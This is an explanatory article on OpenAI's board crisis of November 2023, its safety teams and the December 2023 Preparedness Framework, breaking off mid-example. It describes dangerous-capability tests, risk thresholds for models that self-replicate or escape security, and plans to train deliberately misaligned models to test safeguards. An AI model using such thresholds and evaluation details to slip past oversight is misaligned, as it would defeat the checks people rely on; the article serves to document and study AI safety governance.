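# OpenAI's safety leadership changes and its Preparedness Framework, November 2023 to mid-2024

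## OpenAI's safety teams and board before November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Between November 2023 and July 2024, it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated him within days, and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for AI models that might cause a catastrophe. In the same period, both leaders of its team on superintelligent AI left, the company dissolved the team, and the head of another safety team moved to different work.

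Before November 2023, OpenAI had a nonprofit board with unusual powers, three safety teams, and a review body it shared with Microsoft. Three weeks before the board dismissed Altman, the company also promised to write the rules that became the Preparedness Framework.

### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company under it to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing power and staff. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the structure. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of mission, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority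 of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The legal chain later grew longer. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) traces it as it stood in September 2025: the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a firm called OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. (OpenAI has since recapitalized, and OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes an OpenAI Foundation that appoints the directors of a separate OpenAI Group.)

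In autumn 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI co-founders who still worked there: Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. In March 2019, OpenAI had listed five outsiders alongside the same three insiders.

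According to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from the week of the crisis, the directors were supposed to represent the interests of humanity rather than those of the company's backers. They also decided if and when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system roughly as capable as a person in all areas. The bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and the board answered to nobody else. The board had six directors, so a majority was four, and the three outsiders needed at least one insider's vote to remove anyone.

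The board could also dismiss the chief executive, and did so on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI announced that the directors no longer had confidence in Altman's ability to lead. In the same announcement, OpenAI called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". These were general powers, and OpenAI had not yet published any rule on what the directors should learn about a model's dangers or when they should step in.

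### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

An evaluation is a test of how well a model can perform a task, in this field usually a dangerous one. A mitigation is any step that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for abuse, or guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. A catastrophic risk is a danger of very large-scale harm; KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* gives the examples of mass cyber disruption and help making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

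OpenAI was doing such tests before it had a team devoted to them. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), an update for a British summit on AI safety, describes how the company hired outside cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4, released in March 2023, could help an attacker. They found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough for the model to take in at once, but did poorly at building working attacks. It struggled to list targets for a phishing campaign, but wrote realistic messages when given background on the victim. As mitigations, OpenAI then trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring.

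Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone produce such a weapon, and that the main danger was its ability to find and explain obscure public information. The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this.

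All of this comes from OpenAI's account of its own product. The testing was substantive, but OpenAI did not state what result would have led it to stop the release.

### Three teams

By autumn 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work among three teams. Aleksander Madry, the computer scientist who led the newest team, Preparedness, placed them along a spectrum in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk to AI safety researchers (Madry, 2023). The Safety Systems team, at one end, dealt with people who exploit OpenAI's systems to do harm. The Superalignment team, at the other, dealt with AI systems that themselves harm people. Preparedness took the rest, which Madry described as "bad people doing bad things with AI".

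Safety Systems and Preparedness had similar jobs but worked on different time frames. Safety Systems dealt with products that people were using or soon would be, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives protecting users' privacy and preventing false statements as examples of its work. Preparedness was to study how much more harm bad actors could do as models improved, and how to contain it. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the later rules, divides the work into making current models behave, guarding against new and more capable ones, and preparing for superintelligent ones.

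Madry's distinction was not clear-cut on the "bad AI" side either. His team's list of dangers included a model able to act and replicate on its own, which does not require a bad person. OpenAI had given Preparedness part of the "bad AI" problem, measuring that capability, and left Superalignment to work out how to make such a system follow human intent.

He gave Preparedness three tasks: to measure and track the current level of risk, to forecast how it would develop, and to set up procedures and partnerships to protect against it. He wanted facts to settle these questions, and held that anyone who declared a danger not yet real needed a very good basis for saying so. He also admitted that the field had little science yet. Some of his own language was loose, and he included anything "merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you", which is too vague for a team to measure against.

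The page for the talk is dated 9 December 2023, after Altman's return and nine days before OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI had already described Safety Systems and Superalignment in much the same terms in its October update.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Their *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that existing methods would fail on systems much smarter than humans. The leading method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people judge a model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones.

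Their plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then to run it on a very large scale. Getting there took three kinds of work:

- using AI systems to help people judge tasks too hard for them to judge alone, and studying how a model carries what it has learned over to tasks that nobody can check;
- searching automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings;
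- training misaligned models on purpose, to see whether the team's methods caught them.

Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problem, and conceded that success was not certain.

OpenAI backed the plan with a pledge of computing power: 20% of "the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 (its October update puts the cut-off at June), so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total if it kept buying more.

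In July, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating the 20% of compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which did not strictly promise all of it to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. In October, OpenAI tied the 20% more closely to the team's own effort, but wrote only that it *planned* to dedicate the compute.

OpenAI did not publish its total computing capacity as of mid-2023 or a schedule for giving the team a fifth of it. It could have claimed to keep its pledge either by reserving that fifth throughout the four years or by using an equal amount at some point before they ended. Outsiders could not check whether it had done either. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised allocation.

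### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company needed to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner. It ran the supercomputers OpenAI trained on and put OpenAI's models into products such as Bing Chat. OpenAI explained that the board ruled only on deployment, not on earlier steps such as whether to train a model of a given size. GPT-4 was the first model eligible for the board's review, and OpenAI meant to use the lessons of that review in designing its new policy.

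Microsoft (2023) wrote in its own update for the British summit that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that crossed one was reviewed before it was first released or later used in a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and limited the risks, and the review also covered the search for unnoticed capabilities. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

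Microsoft wrote that the process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4". GPT-4 could still have been the first if the others came later, but neither company named them. Neither gave the threshold when describing the board. Whether the partners always waited for approval is disputed. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's clearance.

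### What OpenAI promised in October 2023

The British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it wanted them to cover, beginning with how they would manage risk as their models grew more capable. OpenAI responded on 26 October 2023 with its summit update and a shorter announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*.

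In the announcement OpenAI introduced the Preparedness team under Madry and named four areas of catastrophic risk for it to follow:

- persuasion tailored to the individual;
- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself going.

OpenAI also opened a competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse, offering $25,000 in credits to each of up to ten winners. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that its models could help with malicious persuasion.

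The team was also to write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" setting out how OpenAI evaluated and monitored its most capable models, what protective actions it would take, and a governance structure for accountability and oversight during development. OpenAI avoided the term "responsible scaling policy", which its competitor Anthropic used for similar rules. It reasoned that a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without making it much larger, so rules tied to scale could miss the increase.

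In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that the policy committed OpenAI to nothing, since it had no numbers and did not establish "what will cause what to happen". He was right about the text, although OpenAI had presented it as a policy still to come. He nevertheless ranked the company's submission second only to Anthropic's.

OpenAI's summit update did not originally use the name "Preparedness Framework", although a copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is dated 26 October 2023 and uses that name throughout. Microsoft, writing for the same summit, referred to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy". Mowshowitz quoted the update soon afterwards, and the quoted sentences match the archived copy except that they have the abbreviation "RDP" in place of the new name. OpenAI must therefore have edited the page later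 and kept the original date. The team announcement still had the old name in a copy from May 2024.

The date of the edit is unknown, but Madry was using the new name by 9 December, when he told his audience that OpenAI was finishing the document. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) covered its publication on 18 December.

OpenAI had promised a governance structure before the board crisis but had not said who would make the decisions. Neither October text gave the board of directors a role in those decisions.

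A company's safety rules and the leaders and staff who apply them can change independently, and its handling of a particular model may follow neither the rules nor the organisation chart. Each event from November 2023 onward therefore requires separate comparisons of the framework's wording, the people and bodies who carry it out, and what OpenAI did in practice.

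## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four were the outside directors D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and Sutskever, an insider whose vote they needed. Altman learned of the decision the next day, on a video call a few minutes before it took effect.

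### The dismissal and the staff revolt

OpenAI announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. The directors wrote that they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. They gave no example of anything he had misstated or held back.

The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit in protest the same day (Fortune, 2023). The senior researchers Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry also resigned. Madry led the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier, and his resignation left it without a leader while it still had to write the company's new safety policy.

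Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but then let the deadline pass. On 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were leaving. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman to run a new AI research team, with Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Madry joining him.

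On 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The outsiders still held three of the four remaining seats, so they could formally have stayed on, but the company would have had almost no staff if the signatories had left.

The two sides reached an agreement on 21 November. OpenAI announced the following day that Altman would return as chief executive (DW, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). The board would consist of Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman gave up their claim to board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

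Altman formally returned on 29 November, when OpenAI published messages to staff from him and from Taylor, the new chairman. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman wrote that he hoped to keep working with Sutskever and that the two were discussing how. He also thanked "Aleksander", evidently Madry, for rejoining, and claimed that the company had not lost a single employee. If that was true, the people who were to carry out the new safety policy were much the same as at the start of November, although the board had changed almost completely.

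Altman named three immediate priorities. The first was to pursue the research plan and invest more in safety, and the second was to focus on products and customers. The third, which he left to the new directors, was to expand the board, improve OpenAI's governance and oversee an independent review of what had happened.

### Who sat on the board

| Period | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
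| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |
| Announced 8 March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

D'Angelo is the only person who served on the board throughout. He voted to dismiss Altman in November and was still a director when the board declared full confidence in Altman in March.

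OpenAI (2024) announced the last set of changes on 8 March 2024. Of the three new directors, Desmond-Hellmann had run the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, Seligman had been general counsel of Sony, and Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. In November, Taylor had promised directors whose experience would run "from technology to safety to policy". The company cited the three directors' experience in technology, nonprofits, board governance and complex regulation, but did not say that any of them had worked on AI safety.

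Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that this had worried her. She told a jury that the directors who arrived after Altman's reinstatement lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The comparison has some basis, since Toner had come to the board from a university centre that studies security and emerging technology. Campbell did not criticise any particular decision by the new directors.

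### The WilmerHale review

A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and, on 8 December 2023, chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The law firm WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the earlier board. It ruled out product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

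WilmerHale criticised the board's procedure. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They believed that removing him would ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. These findings are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original announcement, although WilmerHale judged that the announcement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. Sutskever's later testimony partly explains the discrepancy. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the vote, so the directors may have thought for a long time about whether to remove Altman but given little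 thought to how to do it.

The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board also announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several new committees, but named only one of the committees, on mission and strategy. None of the measures it listed concerned the Preparedness Framework, which had been public for almost three months.

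The review warrants caution, partly because the two directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and he had been running the company again for months when the review ended. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI released a summary but not the investigation report. *The New Yorker* later reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details orally, but someone involved disputed that. Outsiders therefore have WilmerHale's conclusions without the evidence behind them, and cannot tell which incidents its lawyers examined or how they classified them.

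### Safety, or honesty about safety

People close to the board denied from the first days that safety was the cause. When Shear took over, he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Press reports of 22 November instead linked the dismissal to Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, and to a warning about it that staff had reportedly sent to the board. WilmerHale's finding on the pace of development is evidence against that link. According to OODA Loop, when reporters asked Taylor about the review in March, he called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust".

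Toner explained the board's reasoning more fully in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors, for example about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. According to her, two executives had told the board about psychological abuse by Altman and had supported their claims with screenshots and documents.

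In *The Economist* the same month, Toner and McCauley argued that Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and of internal safety procedures. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman and citing WilmerHale in support.

The two pairs of directors were partly addressing different concerns. WilmerHale ruled out concern about "product safety", which most naturally means a fear that something OpenAI had built or was about to release was dangerous. Toner's complaint was about what Altman told the board. A director can lose confidence in a chief executive who misdescribes the checks a model went through without having any particular fear about the model. The "loss of trust" that WilmerHale found could have included such a complaint, but the published summary does not establish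 whether there was one.

This mattered more at OpenAI than it would have at most companies. OpenAI had no published rule on safety reporting, so its directors depended on management to tell them about a model's dangers. McCauley later said that the nonprofit structure, which she had at first found promising, worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

### What witnesses said under oath

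Several of the people involved testified about the crisis in spring 2026, during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, had sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and he wanted the court to remove Altman. Jury selection began in Oakland, California, on 27 April. Musk's lawyers repeatedly raised the dismissal to persuade the jury that Altman's own colleagues did not trust him. Musk also owned a rival AI company, xAI, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

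Toner testified by video. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She said the decision began when Sutskever approached her and confided his own worries.

McCauley's account was similar. The Mendocino Voice reported that she sorted the board's concerns into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. The board had heard of a toxic culture in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty. She came closest to discussing safety when she described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes were about to rise. For McCauley, then, the loss of trust was so serious because of safety.

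Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, the harm he described in the memo was to trust and productivity. An investigation of Altman published a month earlier in *The New Yorker* emphasized safety more. It reported that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages at the board's request, which included a claim that Altman misled executives and directors about safety in particular. Sutskever testified that he changed sides and signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed, but he did not withdraw what he had written about Altman.

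Murati separated her complaints from safety more clearly than any other witness. In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May, she accused Altman of telling different people opposite things and of "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Asked whether he had always been candid with her, she answered "Not always". But Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reported that she described her issues with him as "very much around management". She had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and in November 2023 she pressed the directors for a better justification for his dismissal than the one they gave. She blamed their handling of it for putting OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

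Shivon Zilis, a former director, addressed one of the complaints that Toner had made in 2024. Khaleej Times quoted her as saying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. Zilis worked for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence is less independent than Murati's. Murati also had an interest, since she had left OpenAI and founded a competing company, but her testimony both damaged Altman's credibility and weakened the case for dismissing him.

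Altman took the stand on 12 May. He rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest and told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg.

### Two disputed approvals

If safety concerns contributed to the loss of trust, the most likely sources are two episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board. This joint OpenAI and Microsoft body had to approve the most capable models before either company deployed them.

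*The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without clearance. Campbell was asked about an episode of this kind in court. She testified that Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts openai safety practices under legal scrutiny*, a summary of the trial coverage. The Mendocino Voice covered her testimony the same day without mentioning India. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news article on her appearance, calls the deployment one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

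Microsoft going ahead without clearance would be a failure of the review process, but it is less evidence of a failure by Altman. It would be a reason to dismiss him only if it involved something he did, such as permitting the test or keeping it from the directors. The reported testimony from Toner and McCauley does not establish what he knew about the India test or when. The episode was also about a year old when the board acted, so it fits Toner's description of an accumulating pattern better than it fits the idea of a trigger.

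The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo came closer to Altman's dismissal and rests on firmer evidence. Altman had presented the model, an updated version of GPT-4, at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November 2023, eleven days before he was dismissed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. The lawyer questioning her asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, and she said "No." Murati testified that after speaking to Altman she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that *The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

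Whether the model needed the safety board's review is a separate question from whether Altman misreported what the lawyers had decided. The partners had not published their thresholds for review, and people could reasonably have disagreed about whether an update to an already reviewed model needed another review. Murati's sworn answer bears on the question of what Altman reported. Even if the model was exempt, he would have been wrong to tell her that the legal department had said so when it had not. Her testimony does not establish whether he lied or misunderstood what he had heard, though her answer suggests which she believed.

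At the trial, a stronger version of the claim came from Molo rather than from a witness to the events. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice reported that he was giving his opinion on facts he had been told to assume. His answer is evidence of how a nonprofit board ought to react to such conduct, but not that Altman behaved that way.

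Altman denied in general terms that he was dishonest. The accounts of his day of testimony by Bloomberg and by Ortutay and O'Brien do not include an answer from him about the Indian test or about what he told Murati.

Murati treated the episode as part of her complaint about management. She wanted Altman to lead with clarity and stop undermining her work. Toner, describing what seems to be the same kind of conduct, spoke of inaccurate information about safety processes. Much of the argument over whether "safety" caused the dismissal depends on whether one calls this conduct a management problem or a safety problem. There is strong evidence that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, but only weak evidence that they feared a particular dangerous model. Toner, at least, counted his statements about safety checks among the reasons for the loss of trust.

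On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and that the statute of limitations therefore barred his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board, or whether either model had needed a review that it did not get.

### The framework during the crisis

When the board dismissed Altman, Madry's team was still writing the catastrophic risk policy that OpenAI had announced in October. The directors therefore had no framework to apply, and Altman could not have broken one. The disputes over India and GPT-4 Turbo concerned rules from OpenAI's older arrangement with Microsoft.

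Neither Altman nor Taylor mentioned the Preparedness Framework in their messages of 29 November. OpenAI published it on 18 December, ten days after the committee chose WilmerHale, when the board still had only three members.

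## What the Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a 27-page document that the company expected to revise, bases what OpenAI may do with an AI model on how dangerous the model proves in tests. Staff give the model a risk level in each of four areas, first without safeguards and then with them. Those levels determine how tightly OpenAI must guard the model, whether the company may release it, and whether development may continue.

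The framework covers only catastrophic risk. In a footnote, OpenAI defined this as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. It gave no number for "many". The definition includes threats to humanity's existence as well as much smaller disasters. The framework does not cover biased answers or made-up facts, which OpenAI left to its other safety work.

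### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI kept the four areas it had named in October, with one change. It widened "autonomous replication and adaptation" into "model autonomy", which also covers a model's ability to do AI research. Tests for deception and social engineering come under persuasion. In each category a model rates low, medium, high or critical, and the two upper levels are roughly these:

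| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With tools but no human help, the model finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and demonstrates how to exploit them; or it carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | With tools but no human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software; or it invents and carries out new attacks on well-defended systems from a general goal |
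| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN) | The model enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat; or it helps anyone with basic training in the field to create a threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or it helps anyone at all to create a known one; or, connected to equipment, it completes the whole production process without human help |
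| Persuasion | The model is as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a country | The model can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | The model does new, open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase, a significant step towards improving itself | The model can survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction; or it can escape OpenAI's current security; or it can do AI research entirely alone |

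Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. A model rated medium in cybersecurity might let a skilled attacker do key tasks more than twice as fast. One rated medium in the weapons category gave real help to existing experts, a danger that OpenAI considered limited because they already knew so much. In persuasion, a medium model could produce content about as convincing as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A model reached medium in autonomy if it could string actions together to obtain resources, such as a rented server, or could complete well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project.

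A model's highest risk rating in any category determined how it was treated, so a model rated critical in one category and low in the other three was treated as critical. OpenAI reasoned that dangerous abilities might not all improve at the same speed, so waiting for them to rise together would be reckless.

OpenAI expected its list of four categories to grow. It called them a minimal set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could reasonably envision, and wrote that they were almost certainly not exhaustive. The Preparedness team therefore had to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet thought to test for, by following new research and watching how people misused released models. When it found one, it was to argue for a new category with its own levels. OpenAI's sample scorecard has a fifth row for unknown unknowns, rated low, but the company wrote no thresholds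 for that row, and they seem hard to set for dangers nobody has identified.

Two early commentators thought the framework lacked a category for general ability. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, suggested tracking some mix of intelligence and economic value, because people would feel pressure to hand decisions over to a very useful model. Akash (2024), a forum writer on AI policy, argued in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a model able to design new biological weapons must be dangerously good at scientific reasoning in general. Training it to stop designing weapons would lower its score in the weapons category without reducing its reasoning ability.

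### How OpenAI was to assign a level

The pre-mitigation level describes the model with no safeguards in place. To find it, the Preparedness team tests the base model with prompts written to draw out the ability in question. It also fine-tunes versions of the model, training them further for the particular kind of misuse it is testing. OpenAI wanted the level to reflect the "worst known case", and an ordinary conversation with a chatbot might never reveal what a determined attacker could get out of it.

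The framework required testing before, during and after training, as often as the team needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. This included testing whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted so that a more efficient algorithm counts as extra computing power. Taking account of algorithmic progress fits OpenAI's objection in October to rules tied to scale alone.

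Critics liked the doubling rule best. Anthropic had promised tests only at every fourfold increase in compute. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI's rule gives about four rounds of tests and Anthropic's gives two. The organisation SaferAI, which sent OpenAI comments on the beta, cites earlier research in *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in which the ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Something equally important could therefore appear within a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests. Mowshowitz also praised the rule but warned that drawing out a model's full abilities at every doubling would take time and money. According to Axios, Madry's team had four members, including him, when OpenAI published the beta, and he expected it to grow to 15 to 20.

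To determine the post-mitigation level, the team repeats the same tests on a version of the model with its safeguards on, again looking for the worst known case. This level describes the danger that remains while OpenAI controls the model, and it governs release and further development. The pre-mitigation level guides security, because someone who steals a model's weights may be able to get round its safeguards.

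Even with frequent tests, a model could reach a dangerous level of ability between them. *OpenAI preparedness framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), one of the first detailed responses, pointed out that Anthropic had promised a safety buffer, meaning it would design its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it. OpenAI relied on forecasting instead, so its rules apply both when a model reaches a risk level and when the company predicts that it will. In one of the beta's two example scenarios, the Preparedness team finds a more effective way of prompting and predicts that a model in training will reach the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has adequate safeguards.

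A forecast of this kind could protect better than a buffer if it is accurate. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI gave too little detail about its forecasting, and Mowshowitz doubted that any small team could discover everything internet users would get a model to do after release. SaferAI added that people keep inventing better prompts and tools for models that are already public. Anthropic had promised to repeat its tests every three months for this reason. OpenAI promised to test continually and monitor misuse, which could address the same problem, but it set no testing interval for released models.

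### The three safety baselines

OpenAI called the limits that follow from these levels safety baselines:

- **Security:** if a model reaches, or OpenAI forecasts that it will reach, at least high pre-mitigation risk in any category, the company must harden its security against theft by the time the model gets there.
- **Deployment:** OpenAI may deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below.
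- **Development:** OpenAI may develop further only models with a post-mitigation score of high or below.

A model's risk level in a single category was enough to trigger any of these rules. Under the development rule, OpenAI could keep studying a model above the limit and improving its safeguards, but could not keep making it more capable.

The security rule was the vaguest. OpenAI wrote that hardening "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving information security a higher priority. It left the Security team to judge what was sufficient. Akash contrasted this with Anthropic, which had named the attackers it meant to keep out. At Anthropic's next level of danger, criminals and other non-state groups should be unlikely to succeed, and governments should succeed only at significant expense.

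SaferAI objected that OpenAI could train a model capable of helping an undergraduate make a biological weapon without improving its existing security. Taken literally, the security rule forbids this, because such a model would be rated high in the weapons category, and a high rating requires hardened security. But OpenAI described hardened security too vaguely for an outsider to distinguish it from the security the company already had. SaferAI proposed a standard under which only state-sponsored attackers could steal a model rated medium and nobody could steal one rated high.

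The framework also required "dependable evidence" that a model with critical pre-mitigation risk was aligned well enough not to start a critical-level task unless someone explicitly instructed it to. Because this condition depended on the risk level before safeguards, OpenAI could not avoid it by adding safeguards that lowered the final score. The condition covered only what a model did on its own initiative, so OpenAI had to rely on its other protections when a person gave the instruction.

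OpenAI did not explain what would count as dependable evidence or assign a team to produce it. Superalignment was the natural choice, but the beta names it only as one of several teams that would contribute to the scorecard and recommend safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the beta's focus on misuse was reasonable for the time but wanted OpenAI to eventually define dependable evidence. Mowshowitz could imagine a model with critical weapons knowledge that was harmless until somebody asked it the wrong question. He found this much harder to imagine for cybersecurity or autonomy, and he did not see how OpenAI could obtain such evidence at all for persuasion.

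### The rules applied to an invented model

Suppose OpenAI trains a new model and the tests give these results:

| Category | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Medium |
| CBRN | Medium | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

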